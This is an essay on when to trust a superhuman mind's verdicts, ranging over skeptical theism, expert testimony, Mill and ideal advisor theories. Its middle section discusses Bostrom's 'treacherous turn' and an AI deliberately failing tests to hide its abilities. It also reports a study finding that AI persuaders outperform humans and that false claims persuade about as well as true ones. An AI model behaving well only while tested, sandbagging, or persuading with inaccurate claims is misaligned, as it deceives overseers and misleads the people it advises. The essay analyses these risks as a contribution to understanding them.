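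The test also depends on her keeping the coin secret and shuffling the names fairly. If the mind could see the coin, or recognize network A from the way she always shuffled it, the mind could answer correctly even if the networks were the same.

By the end, she has very strong evidence that the networks are different but doesn't know why. The mind would give the same answers whether it had noticed something simple, such as the two trios, or had compared every possible renaming. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that interactive proofs also exist for any yes-or-no question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would take an extremely long time. This includes whether the first player can force a win in many board games with a limited number of moves. A far more capable mind could therefore make some claims that a person could check but could never have worked out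 herself.

Lean and interactive proofs both require a claim that is exact enough to test. "No renaming turns A into B" is exact, because everyone can agree on what a renaming is and when two lists match, but "This marriage was a mistake" is not. Suppose a superhuman mind says that it can recognize such marriages from the couple's letters. The checker could collect letters from couples who later divorced and couples who stayed together, remove the names and dates, and ask the mind which group each couple belongs to. If she used a secret coin flip to decide which group each couple came from, and the mind got 20 right in a row, she could be confident that it can tell the groups apart. But some couples who stay together would have been happier apart, and some who divorce are glad to have married. She would have tested a claim about divorce, and would still have to decide how divorce relates to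 whether a marriage was a mistake.

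## When to trust a judgement whose reasons one cannot follow

Suppose a superhuman mind tells a couple that their marriage was a mistake, for reasons too complicated for them to follow. They cannot check this judgement by computer, as they could a proof written in Lean, and they may not know what would count as a test of it. Philosophers of religion have argued about a similar case for decades. Many believers think that God has good reasons for permitting terrible things, and that humans often cannot see those reasons. Critics answer that if nobody can find a reason after a long search, there probably isn't one.

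### The fawn in the forest fire

In 1979 the philosopher William Rowe described a fawn that is horribly burned in a forest fire and lies in agony for several days before it dies. An all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God could have prevented this, and Rowe thought such a God would permit it only if doing so was necessary for some greater good or to prevent something at least as bad. But nobody can think of a good that required it. The fawn did not bring the fire on itself by choosing badly, and the pain did not improve its character. Rowe inferred that there was probably no such good, and so probably no God.

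Skeptical theism holds that our failure to see a reason God might have for permitting an evil is poor evidence that no such reason exists. Despite the name, an atheist can accept it, because it concerns only what humans should expect to notice if God existed. The philosopher Stephen Wykstra brought the idea into the modern debate in 1984. He later called Rowe's reasoning a "noseeum" inference, after a biting insect that people can hardly see.

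### When seeing no reason is evidence that there is none

According to Wykstra, "I see no reason" supports "there is no reason" only if we would probably see a reason if there were one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* gives the example of a doctor who drops a needle, looks at it and announces that it is free of bacteria. Looking could show whether the needle was bent, but not whether it was contaminated, because a contaminated needle would look the same as a clean one.

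Suppose we start out thinking that the fawn's suffering is as likely as not to have a justifying reason. Of 200 such cases, we would expect 100 to have a reason and 100 to have none. If we miss 95 percent of existing reasons, we will see no reason in 195 cases, and 95 of those, or about 49 percent, will have one. Failing to see a reason therefore lowers the probability only from 50 percent to about 49. If we miss just 10 percent of existing reasons, we will see none in 110 cases, of which 10 have one, so the probability falls to about 9 percent.

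So the two sides disagree mainly about how often we would miss a reason that exists. Wykstra first claimed that suffering like the fawn's was no evidence for atheism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that by 1996 he considered this "reckless" and accepted that the evidence favours atheism, though not enough to justify believing it. Probability theory supports his later view, because failing to see a reason is at least slight evidence that there isn't one, unless we would be certain to miss it.

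Critics also objected to how he had worded the condition. A day-care centre reports that a child has slept at nap time every day for three months, and her father concludes that she will sleep today. The record would be the same even if she were not going to sleep today, so the condition seems to forbid an ordinary and sensible inference. Wykstra and Timothy Perrine answered by restating the condition as a probability. On their version, someone with no opinion who sees no reason can come to believe that there is none only if the chance of missing a reason is below one half. This is not a demanding standard, since at exactly one half the calculation above still gives a 33 percent chance that there is a reason.

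### Infants, peppers and grandmasters

Wykstra argues that we would usually miss God's reasons, just as a baby cannot see why its parents let a doctor hurt it. We cannot infer from the baby's failure to see a reason whether its parents have one. He adds that more capable parents plan further ahead, so a greater mind would probably have more reasons that we cannot see.

The analogy with parents and children makes it plausible that we miss a large share of God's reasons, but it doesn't establish how large. An infant understands almost none of its parents' reasons, while a ten-year-old understands many of them. To know which child we resemble, we would already need to know what share of God's reasons we miss, which is the question in dispute.

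William Alston and Michael Bergmann instead question whether the goods we know of are an adequate sample. Rowe had restated his case as an ordinary generalization, that no good we know of would justify the fawn's suffering, so no good at all would. A gardener can reasonably conclude that hot peppers don't flower in early spring after growing many varieties and seeing none flower then, but not after growing only habaneros. Alston points out that nobody picked the goods we know of at random from all goods, and nobody has a list of the rest to compare them with.

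Bergmann holds that we have no good reason to think the goods we know of are representative of all possible goods. He says the same about evils, and about the connections between goods and the evils they require. Even if a familiar good justifies some suffering, we might not see how that good requires it. Similarly, a chess novice knows that a grandmaster wants to win but often cannot see how a particular move helps. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero had the same difficulty when it moved a bishop too far and then brought it back.

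Bergmann claims only that we cannot tell whether our sample is representative. This makes his position harder to refute than Wykstra's, but also harder to use, because someone who has no idea how often we would miss a reason cannot calculate 49 percent, 9 percent, or any other figure.

### A hundred fires

The fawn's suffering is one of many such cases. Suppose that either every evil has a justifying reason or none does, with even odds, and that we examine 100 evils and see no reason for any of them. If the reasons existed and we had a 95 percent chance of missing each one, independently of the others, the chance of missing all 100 would be about 0.6 percent. The probability that the reasons exist would then fall from 50 percent to about 0.6 percent, even though each case alone is very weak evidence.

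Perrine and Wykstra reply that the cases are not separate, and compare them to sunrises. A single sunrise is evidence against the theory that the Earth circles the Sun while always keeping the same face towards it. Neither that sunrise nor the next thousand count against the theory that the Earth also spins. Similarly, a few unexplained evils may rule out a God who always makes his reasons plain, but if God's reasons are usually beyond us, we should expect to miss them again and again.

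This is a fair point about probability, and it applies well beyond religion. A hundred observations are much stronger evidence than one only if each had an independent chance of a different result.

### Good parents explain what they can

Rowe thought the comparison with parents worked against Wykstra. A loving parent may let a surgeon hurt a child for reasons the child cannot understand, but she stays by the bed, holds the child's hand and explains as much as she can. Many people suffer without any sign of such comfort. If God were like a good parent, Rowe argued, he would tell us his reasons, or at least let us know that he had some.

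Bergmann can answer that God's silence might itself serve a good we do not know of. This is consistent, but the same answer would work for anything God did or failed to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this danger to how astronomers once saved the theory that Mars circles the Earth by adding circles to its path until it fitted the observations. Skeptical theists need an independent reason to expect the silence, and Wykstra offers one. Much of physics lies deep below the surface, and he thinks that a God who made such a world might have made its moral order equally deep. That might explain why God's reasons are hard to find, but it does much less to explain why God does not comfort people who suffer, as a parent would by holding a child's hand.

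### Whether to untie the child

Michael Almeida and Graham Oppy objected in 2003 that skeptical theism would undermine everyday moral judgement. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar John Danaher illustrates this with someone walking in the woods who finds a small child tied to a tree, bleeding and close to death. The walker should obviously free the child and call an ambulance. But if God may have an unseen reason for permitting this suffering, rescuing the child might thwart his purpose.

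Skeptical theists have several replies. Bergmann and Michael Rea say that believers can rely on God's commands, which include helping people in need. David Anderson points out that the good may come from God's leaving the matter to us rather than from the suffering itself. A mother who lets her son risk a bad mark by neglecting his homework wants him to become responsible, and she would be delighted if he sat down and worked. Daniel Howard-Snyder argues that the problem is not unique to skeptical theism. If the right act is the one with the best consequences overall, nobody ever knows which act that is. If an act's rightness depends instead on things we can know, God's unseen reasons don't affect it.

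Another reply is that unseen reasons may point either way. Suppose that, as far as anyone can see, freeing the child does 10 units of good. Suppose too that the unseen consequences are equally likely to add 1,000 units or take away 1,000. Freeing the child will then turn out for the worse half the time. On average, though, it still does 10 units of good, so the walker should do it, even with no idea whether it will turn out for the best.

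The weak point is the assumption that the unseen consequences balance. Bergmann's theses do not support it, since he claims only that we cannot tell what the unknown goods and evils are like. But without a reason to think that the unseen consequences favour leaving the child tied up, it would be very strange to let them outweigh the consequences we can see.

Advice from a superhuman mind could supply such a reason if the advice was reliable. If the mind told the walker to leave the child alone, and it gave this advice much more often when leaving was better than when it was not, the unseen consequences would no longer look balanced.

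### Unseen reasons to lie

In 2010 the philosopher Erik Wielenberg argued that skeptical theists cannot trust what God tells them. Suppose God promises an afterlife without suffering. A believer may see no reason for God to lie about this, but skeptical theists hold that she should not conclude that there is none. Parents sometimes lie to small children for the children's own good, for example by saying that the dead dog has gone to live on a farm.

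Bergmann replies that we know many things without first ruling out that God is deceiving us. That seems right about whether it is raining, since we can look out of the window. The reply helps less with the afterlife, where God's word may be the only evidence. *Sceptical theism and divine truths* also rejects the choice Wielenberg presents between giving up the defence against Rowe and giving up knowledge that rests only on God's word.

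Wielenberg has since changed his diagnosis and now blames the great amount of unexplained evil in the world and what he takes to be the Christian God's record of deceiving people about future events. Believers will dispute that record, but people can at least examine it, which they cannot do with an unseen reason to lie.

### A mind that nobody assumes to be good

Danaher noticed in 2015 that some people who worry about artificial intelligence argue much as skeptical theists do. His main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine far more intelligent than humans might have goals that are disastrous for us. Critics suggested keeping such a machine in a closed environment and testing it until its behaviour showed that it was safe. Bostrom answered that a hostile machine would realize it was being tested and behave well until it was too powerful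 for anyone to stop. He called the moment its behaviour changed the "treacherous turn".

Skeptical theists deny that suffering is probably pointless just because it looks pointless, and Bostrom likewise denies that a machine is probably harmless just because it looks harmless. Both appeal to the gap between our minds and a greater one. Wykstra's condition also applies to the machine. Suppose we begin with even odds that it is hostile, and that a harmless machine would always pass our test while a hostile one would pass 95 percent of the time. Passing then lowers the probability of hostility only to about 49 percent. Even a hundred tests add little if whatever gets a hostile machine through one gets it through the rest.

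Danaher thinks this leads to one of two conclusions. The first is that Bostrom has gone too far. A machine might also hide its intelligence by failing tests on purpose, and in that case, Danaher wrote, a self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson might already be plotting. On this view, people cannot give up every inference from past behaviour because of what is barely possible. The second is that Bostrom is right, and people should be even more alarmed than he was and stop building such machines. Danaher finds the second conclusion somewhat more persuasive for machines than for God. Theists believe that everything in the universe is God's work and is therefore evidence about him, whereas a few tests in a closed environment provide very little evidence about a machine.

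One can avoid both extremes by asking how likely a hostile machine would be to pass each test. A test would be stronger evidence if the machine could not recognize it as a test. We have to investigate whether it could, because we cannot infer this from the machine's good behaviour.

We cannot presume that a superhuman mind's unseen reasons are good. Skeptical theists can say that the fawn's suffering probably has a justification *if God exists*, because they define God as perfectly good, but nobody defines a superhuman mind that way. A novice should assume that a grandmaster's move has a purpose even when she cannot see it, but if she is playing against the grandmaster, that purpose is to beat her.

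Rowe's remark about good parents is more useful here. A skeptical theist can say that a perfectly good being must have some reason for its silence, but we have no such grounds for excusing a superhuman mind that can speak our language. If such a mind claimed that it could not put any part of its case against the marriage into words, the couple would have some reason to doubt that it had a case. They could at least check a partial explanation.

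### Simon says

People accept most of what they know about science and history, and even their own birthdays, on someone else's word. A superhuman mind's verdict might be testimony too. If so, the couple need to know what makes testimony worth accepting.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko invented a story about trusting a judgement whose reasons one cannot follow after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. They proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, using a computer to work through more cases than a person could check by hand. *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time* (Calude, 2001) says that this forced mathematicians to question what they meant by a proof.

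In "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance", Tymoczko (1986) imagines a Martian mathematical genius called Simon. Simon first proves new results in the usual way, then starts to leave out parts of his proofs, saying that they are too long to print but that he has verified them himself. At first he does this only for routine steps, and later for whole theorems. Other Martians can reconstruct only some of the proofs. Simon's prestige is so great that they accept all his results and enter them in their books under the heading "Simon says".

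Tymoczko thinks the Martians are no longer doing mathematics. He sees no difference in form between "Simon says" and "the computer says", since both appeal to an authority. If we accept the computer and not Simon, it must be because we have good evidence that the computer is reliable. Engineers know how it works and other people can rerun the program on other machines, whereas the Martians have only Simon's reputation to go on.

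They do have some evidence, though, because the proofs they could reconstruct were correct. But these were presumably the easier ones. If Simon is right in all 50 cases that other Martians can follow, he is clearly very good at problems of that difficulty. He may still make mistakes in the longer arguments that only he can follow, and nobody would find out.

### How a novice can choose between experts

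When two doctors disagree, a patient without medical training has to decide which one to believe. The philosopher John Hardwig thought that a layperson's trust in an expert is always blind, because the layperson does not have the expert's reasons. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, disagrees. He points out that a patient who lacks the doctor's reasons may still have reasons of her own to think that one doctor's are better than the other's. He lists five kinds of evidence she could use:

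- the arguments that the experts give, and how well they answer each other
- whether other experts agree
- credentials, and ratings by people who can judge experts
- signs of interest or bias
- the experts' track records

Goldman has in mind human experts, whose claims can usually be assessed by their colleagues. Some of these signs are much weaker evidence when no human can assess the answers.

Credentials lose the most value as evidence when the judgement comes from a superhuman mind. A medical degree is evidence of knowledge because examiners who knew medicine thought that the student did too. No human examiner could certify that a superhuman mind was right about matters no human can understand, and if another superhuman mind certified it, people would need a reason to trust that second mind.

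Arguments are little better. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice cannot tell whether it is true. Much of an expert's argument is esoteric, so he suggests that the novice watch how the experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other can answer none, the first probably knows more. But he warns that a skilled debater can seem better informed than she is. Two superhuman minds might both answer every objection fluently, and the couple could then judge only which answers sounded better.

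Agreement between experts is useful only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose an expert says yes 80 percent of the time when the answer is yes, and 20 percent of the time when it is no. Starting from even odds, her yes raises the probability to 80 percent. If a second, fully independent expert of the same quality also says yes, it rises to about 94 percent. But if the second expert always repeats what the first one says, the probability stays at 80 percent, even though she is just as reliable. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their opinions add nothing to his. He shows that the same can be true of an expert who copies only some of the time. If she follows the first expert 40 percent of the time, and is no more likely to do so when the first is right than when the first is wrong, her agreement adds nothing.

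Several superhuman minds that learned from the same material might make the same mistakes. Their agreement would help the couple only if they knew that the minds had reached their verdict in different ways, and it may take an expert to find that out.

Evidence of bias is more useful, because the couple can assess it without understanding the subject. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies funded by non-profit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. A reader can use this without knowing any oncology. The couple could likewise ask who built the mind, who pays for it and who would gain from a divorce. Finding nothing suspicious would be less informative, because Wykstra's condition applies here too. If the mind had aims of its own and was good at hiding them, they would probably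 still find nothing.

Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of expertise. A novice cannot check an expert's present claim, but some claims become easy to check later. Nobody without training could have said in 2001 whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that novices don't, even if they never learn her method.

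Checking past predictions against what happened works just as well for a superhuman mind, and no human has to follow the reasoning. However, the answer must eventually become plain. A prediction that a couple will quarrel about money within two years would meet this condition, but a verdict that their marriage was a mistake might never do so. If the mind's predictions about quarrels, illnesses and divorces were nearly always right, that would be good evidence that it understood how marriages go. It would be weaker evidence that it knew which marriages are worth having, since one can forecast a quarrel perfectly without knowing how much it matters. Nor would it rule out hidden aims, because a mind that had them would have every reason to be accurate about whatever people could check.

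### Being convinced

The couple might ask the mind to explain its verdict and then decide whether they are convinced. Wykstra's condition applies here too. Their being convinced is evidence that the verdict is true only if they would probably not have been convinced had it been false.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared the persuasiveness of AI systems and skilled human persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. Nobody told the participants which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

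Some of the human persuaders had qualified through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

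| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift in ratings | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

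Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group of humans. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

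The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, those who made more such claims changed people's minds more.

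Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated as accurate ones with persuasion and with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false, with a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Nobody randomly assigned participants to hear falsehoods, so these are only associations. But they suggest that a bad case would have convinced participants about as well as a good one, provided it contained enough claims.

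None of this shows that the AI led people to wrong conclusions. Some of the systems were more accurate on average than the humans, and there may be no single right answer about a policy. The persuaders also argued for only one side of each proposal, so we do not know whether the AI could have talked the same people into either view. The participants were paid strangers typing about politics, and they might be harder to persuade about their own marriages, which they know well. The AI's lead was larger among people who knew less about the issue, but it was still 5.4 points among the better informed.

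In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, five to ten months after most of the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. A couple who waited most of a year before acting on the mind's advice might lose much of their conviction. Waiting would protect them from a decision made in the first fifteen minutes, but it would not tell them whether the advice was good, because people can forget a sound argument as easily as a bad one.

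## Whether human lives look different from a wider point of view

The mind advising the couple might also claim authority because it knows more than they do and has enjoyed better things, so it can better judge how good their lives are. An adult could claim much the same about a child. John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for deferring to such a judge in *Utilitarianism* (1861).

### Mill's pig and fool

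Mill, a hedonist, thought that only pleasure and freedom from pain are good in themselves. Critics called this a philosophy for pigs. He answered that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount, and that people who have experienced two pleasures should judge which is better. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, and not because they feel they ought to, it is the better pleasure. If they would not give it up for any quantity of the other that their nature allows them to enjoy, it is so much better that the amounts hardly matter. If they disagree, the majority decides.

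Mill concluded that "it is better to be a human being dissatisfied than a pig satisfied", and better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. If the pig or the fool disagreed, Mill argued, it would be because they know only their own side of the question. He did not claim that Socrates would be more contented, since a creature with few capacities has the best chance of satisfying them all. He thought people confuse this contentment with happiness.

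If a superhuman mind had enjoyed both our pleasures and its own, and would not exchange its own for any amount of ours, then by Mill's rule ours would be the lower pleasures. Our disagreement would count for no more than a pig's. But the rule only ranks pleasures. Mill never said that a pig's pleasures were worthless, and a lower ranking for ours would not show that our lives were bad.

### Whether the judge knows both sides

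Socrates has never been a pig, and has eaten and slept only with a man's memories and expectations. The philosopher Michael Hauskeller, who has written on Mill's account of human and animal pleasures, notes that humans, because of how we are made, need specifically human pleasures to stay satisfied. That is a good reason for Socrates not to change places with the pig, but we learn little from it about how good the pig's life is for the pig.

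Some people have experienced both a narrower and a wider point of view. A woman who learns to read at forty can compare her evenings before and after. An adult's memory of being four is less reliable. If he is bored when he sits in a sandpit now, he would be wrong to conclude that his daughter is bored there too.

A superhuman mind might also have trouble judging human pleasures it has never felt. If it can always identify the murderer by the second page of a detective story, it has never enjoyed the suspense, however much it knows about how suspense affects a reader's pulse. A mind that had once been human would be a better judge, though it might remember our pleasures the way adults remember childhood games.

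Mill also had to explain why some people who know the higher pleasures choose the lower ones. He blamed weakness of character, and thought that many of these people had lost the capacity to enjoy the higher ones. This may often be true, but it lets anyone who applies his test dismiss the judges who choose the lower pleasures. If a superhuman mind tried human life and decided to stay, other superhuman minds could say that it was no longer competent to judge.

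### Haydn and the oyster

Roger Crisp, in *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), imagines a soul in heaven waiting for a life on Earth. An angel offers it the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will be successful, cheerful and popular and will die at 77. The alternative is the life of an oyster, with nothing but mild pleasure, like that of a very drunk person floating in a warm bath. The angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

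Suppose a year as Haydn contains 1,000 units of pleasure and a year as the oyster contains one. Haydn's 77 years then contain 77,000 units, and an oyster that lived for 77,001 years would have more. A hedonist who only adds up pleasure must tell the soul to choose the oyster. Most people would choose Haydn, and Mill can agree with them because he thinks Haydn's pleasures are of a higher kind.

People may choose Haydn's life over the oyster's for other reasons. Haydn wrote symphonies and had friends, so their choice may show that pleasure is not the only thing that matters. They may also imagine being bored by a million years in the bath, although the oyster would not be.

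It is also hard to see where the higher kind begins. Suppose we can make a life twice as long by making it 1 percent less rich. That seems a good trade, since the total pleasure nearly doubles. But fewer than 700 such trades would take a life from 1,000 units of pleasure a year down to one. If each trade is an improvement, the very long oyster life is better than Haydn's. Anyone who would refuse the oyster's life however long it is has to say that at least one of these trades is bad.

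The same difficulty arises if a superhuman mind claims that no length of human life could equal one year of its own. If a series of small steps connects its life to ours, the mind has to say which step down no amount of extra time could make up for. Even if it can, our lives might still be well worth living, just as a soul choosing between the oyster's life and no life might reasonably choose the oyster's.

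### An advisor with the person's own concerns

Mill's judges choose between pleasures on everyone's behalf. Other philosophers have looked for a judge who starts from the concerns of the person whose life is being judged. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay on LessWrong, explains why with two examples. In the first, a man wants to drink a glass of bleach that he thinks is water, which suggests that what is good for him may be what he would want if he knew everything relevant. In the second, he wants to see a film. Looking up the times would be good for him, but a version of him who knew everything would not want to, because he would already know them.

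An ideal advisor, a fully informed and rational version of the person, avoids this problem. What is good for the actual person is what the advisor would want for him. The advisor doesn't need the film times but can see that the man does.

Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls had proposed related ideas, but the best-known version comes from Peter Railton. He held that a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he saw his situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. *Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed self, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

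Lonnie-Plus has Lonnie's constitution and cares about his recovery. A superhuman mind need not have that constitution or care about his recovery, so intelligence alone would not make it anyone's ideal advisor. It might still try to work out what a person's ideal advisor would say. This is roughly the idea behind coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for artificial intelligence. The LessWrong essay points out that a definition of a person's good has to be right in every case, but a method of estimating it can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong.

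### Comparing lives that one person could not live

David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argues that nobody could do the advisor's job. He thinks some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one may prevent a person from experiencing another without bias. For example, an advisor who had been a city lawyer could not find out what life is like for a woman in a closed religious community who has never heard how other people live, because the advisor would still remember the city.

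Sobel considers an advisor who lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and gets her memories back at the end. But remembering the religious life among a thousand others is very different from living it, and she may no longer be able to judge it fairly. The sudden return of so many memories might also drive her mad. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but a person who could do so might be too unlike the original woman to set the standard for what is good for her.

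The writer gwern replies in *Against Utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post about Sobel's paper, that going mad is a human weakness that a more powerful mind need not share. gwern also thinks that Sobel's argument fails if the advisor is allowed a few mistakes. The post describes Stephen Campbell's suggestion that the advisor compare lives two at a time and award points. Four lives would need six comparisons, and 10,000 lives would need about 50 million. The advisor would still need a fair grasp of both lives in each pair, so the suggestion does not answer Sobel if the two are the lawyer's life and the religious woman's.

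One commenter on the post doubts that judging lives is so hard. In the commenter's example, Alice and Bob each live for one day. Alice spends it reading a good book, and Bob spends it being beaten up by angry baboons. We don't need to have lived both days to know which is better. This is right, and it means that a superhuman mind could judge many lives correctly from descriptions. It is less clear that descriptions would be enough to compare two good lives with different attractions.

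Connie Rosati doubts that the idea of an ideal advisor makes sense. Norlin (1995) explains her point with ice cream in a review of her paper. Someone can taste both licorice and peach without becoming a different person. But someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity is choosing which feelings to develop. To appreciate both lives fully, the advisor would have to change so completely from one to the other that it would have no character of its own, and so no basis for preferring either.

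Rosati also argues that a person's good must connect with something the person cares about. For example, a man might freely tell his friends their faults. His advisor needs empathy to understand how much this hurts them, but if the man has none, he may not care what an empathetic advisor wants for him. Norlin compares him to someone who hates chocolate and need not order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to.

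Norlin thinks that Rosati has found serious difficulties but has not proved that such an advisor is impossible. Rosati's objections also apply only to an advisor who knows everything. We could instead ask what the person would want if she knew everything she herself could know. This would save the theory but give a superhuman mind less authority, because anything that mind knew that she could never grasp would no longer help to settle what was good for her.

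People's wishes also change, which complicates matters further. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes someone who will wish to be single if he marries and married if he stays single. A superhuman mind could foresee this and still not know which wishes to follow. Sobel raises a similar objection to ideal advisors, since a man's informed self at 30 might disagree with his informed self at 70.

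The LessWrong essay suggests a kind of parliament, an idea it takes from Nick Bostrom, in which many versions of the person vote and make deals. Voting alone may not settle the matter. Suppose the man can go to sea, farm or work in the city. At 30 he ranks them in that order. At 50 he prefers farming, then the city, then the sea, and at 70 the city, then the sea, then farming. By two votes to one, the sea beats farming, farming beats the city and the city beats the sea. The versions might break this cycle by making deals, but the result would then depend on the bargaining rules, which somebody would have to choose.

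### An advisor who would rather we were dead

Sobel's most disturbing objection is that an advisor who has known much better lives might think its actual self would be better off dead. People sometimes say the same about themselves when they imagine surviving an accident with severe brain damage. Both the advisor and these people may be reacting to how far the life would fall below the one they know, rather than to how good it would be.

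Someone commenting on the LessWrong essay compares this to the finding that people feel losses about twice as strongly as gains of the same size. But loss aversion alone would not make the advisor prefer death to an ordinary human life. If death is worth 0, an ordinary life 10 and the advisor's life 100, then from the advisor's position an ordinary life is a loss of 90 and death is a loss of 100. Doubling both makes them 180 and 200, so death is still worse. The advisor would prefer death only if it counted the ordinary life as a loss of 90 and death as no loss, which is a mistake that a mind free of reasoning errors should not make.

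Another person suggests that the advisor would rather raise the human to its own level than recommend suicide. Perhaps it would, but this does not settle what the human's present life is worth.

Railton's wording helps in part. Because the advisor says what it would want its actual self to want, it does not have to want that life for itself. An advisor that has come to find dominoes tedious can still want its actual self to play on Thursdays and enjoy it. But the wording does not help the advisor hold in mind and compare lives that no single person could live. It also does not rule out the verdict Sobel fears, since the advisor might, given its actual self's situation, want that self to want to die.

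We could require the advisor to care how the life goes for the person living it, and not to measure that life against the advisor's own. This would solve the problem, but it would also mean that something other than the advisor's wishes made the life good. The advisor would then be well informed about how good the life is, but could still be wrong.

The philosopher David Enoch makes a similar point in a passage quoted in a reader's comment on gwern's post. We want a watch to have a charged battery because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, any reading would be correct and the battery would not matter. So if a person's wishes make things good for her, Enoch asks, why should we consult only her informed wishes? One possible answer is that the man who reaches for the bleach already wants water, so information helps him get what he wants, and we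 need not assume a good independent of his wishes. This answer is much less convincing when the information would give him entirely new wants.

### Nagel on absurdity

A mind with a wider view might also judge that human lives, good or bad, do not matter much. People often come to this conclusion themselves by thinking about how small they are and how soon they will die. Thomas Nagel argues in "The Absurd" (1971) that these are bad reasons. If nothing we do now will matter in a million years, then by the same reasoning nothing that will be true in a million years matters now, including the fact that our actions will not matter then. If a life of seventy years is absurd, one that lasted forever could be infinitely absurd. And if we are absurd at our present size, it is hard to see why we would be less absurd if we filled the universe.

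Nagel thinks that a situation is absurd when there is an obvious gap between what someone is trying to do and how things are, as when a person declares his love over the telephone to a recorded announcement. He argues that human life in general is absurd because we cannot help taking it seriously, yet we can always step back and see that our concerns depend on standards we could not defend without relying on them. Even after seeing this, we go on taking our lives seriously. He does not think a mouse's life is absurd, because a mouse cannot step back and examine its life in this way.

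A superhuman mind would not escape this. If it could step back as we do, it would find that its own projects, however grand, rested on standards it took for granted. If it couldn't, it would be more like the mouse. In *The absurdity of life*, Luper-Foy (1992) replies that Nagel exaggerates how inescapable absurdity is, because we can reduce it by changing our plans and how we justify them, though he accepts that there are limits to this. A more capable mind might be better at reducing it, but that would not show that its concerns were more important than ours.

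A mind with a wider view than ours could not make our lives meaningful by finding a use for them. Nagel imagines learning that other creatures had bred us for food. We would have a role in something larger, but it would not be clear why that should matter to us, and we could still ask what the creatures' own lives were for. He thinks that ordinary reasons do not need a larger purpose behind them. For example, it makes sense to take aspirin for a headache even if one's life has no place in a larger plan.

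### Kahane on an almost empty universe

The observable universe is at least 93 billion light years across and contains perhaps 300 sextillion stars. In *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, Kahane (2013) argues that this scale cannot make us unimportant. He quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that Isaac Newton was much smaller than a hippopotamus, but we don't value him less for it. If pain is bad because of how it feels, it is equally bad whatever the size of the universe.

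The philosopher Simon Blackburn has written that nothing human would have meaning to a witness who could see all of space and time. Kahane thinks people who say this are imagining a witness who is far away. A person on a distant hill may not notice someone crying, but that is because she knows less than a person nearby. A witness who took in everything would know about every toothache on Earth.

Another objection, from Bernard Williams, is that there is no cosmic point of view, and that our activities can be important only from our own point of view. Kahane replies that he is asking what deserves attention when we consider everything at once, not where value comes from. We can ask this even if all value depends on human attitudes, just as we can ask what deserves attention in one town.

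Kahane thinks we might be insignificant, but he distinguishes this from lacking value. A thing is significant if it has or brings about enough value to make a real difference, and so deserves attention. Significance depends on what else there is. A stain on a suit is a little bad in any circumstances, but someone who has just witnessed a tragedy should not be thinking about it. Walt Whitman, after a week among soldiers wounded in the American Civil War, wrote to his mother that "really nothing we call trouble seems worth talking about."

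So our significance depends on what else of value the universe contains. Stars and empty space seem to contain none. If no other planet has life, humans and other animals may be the only things in the universe that matter. If there are very many other civilizations, Kahane says our significance would be "massively diluted". He gives no figures, but if we ignore other animals and suppose that every civilization has the same value, our share of the total is 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of civilizations including ours.

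| | We are alone | One of a million equal civilizations |
|---|---|---|
| Value of human lives | 1 | 1 |
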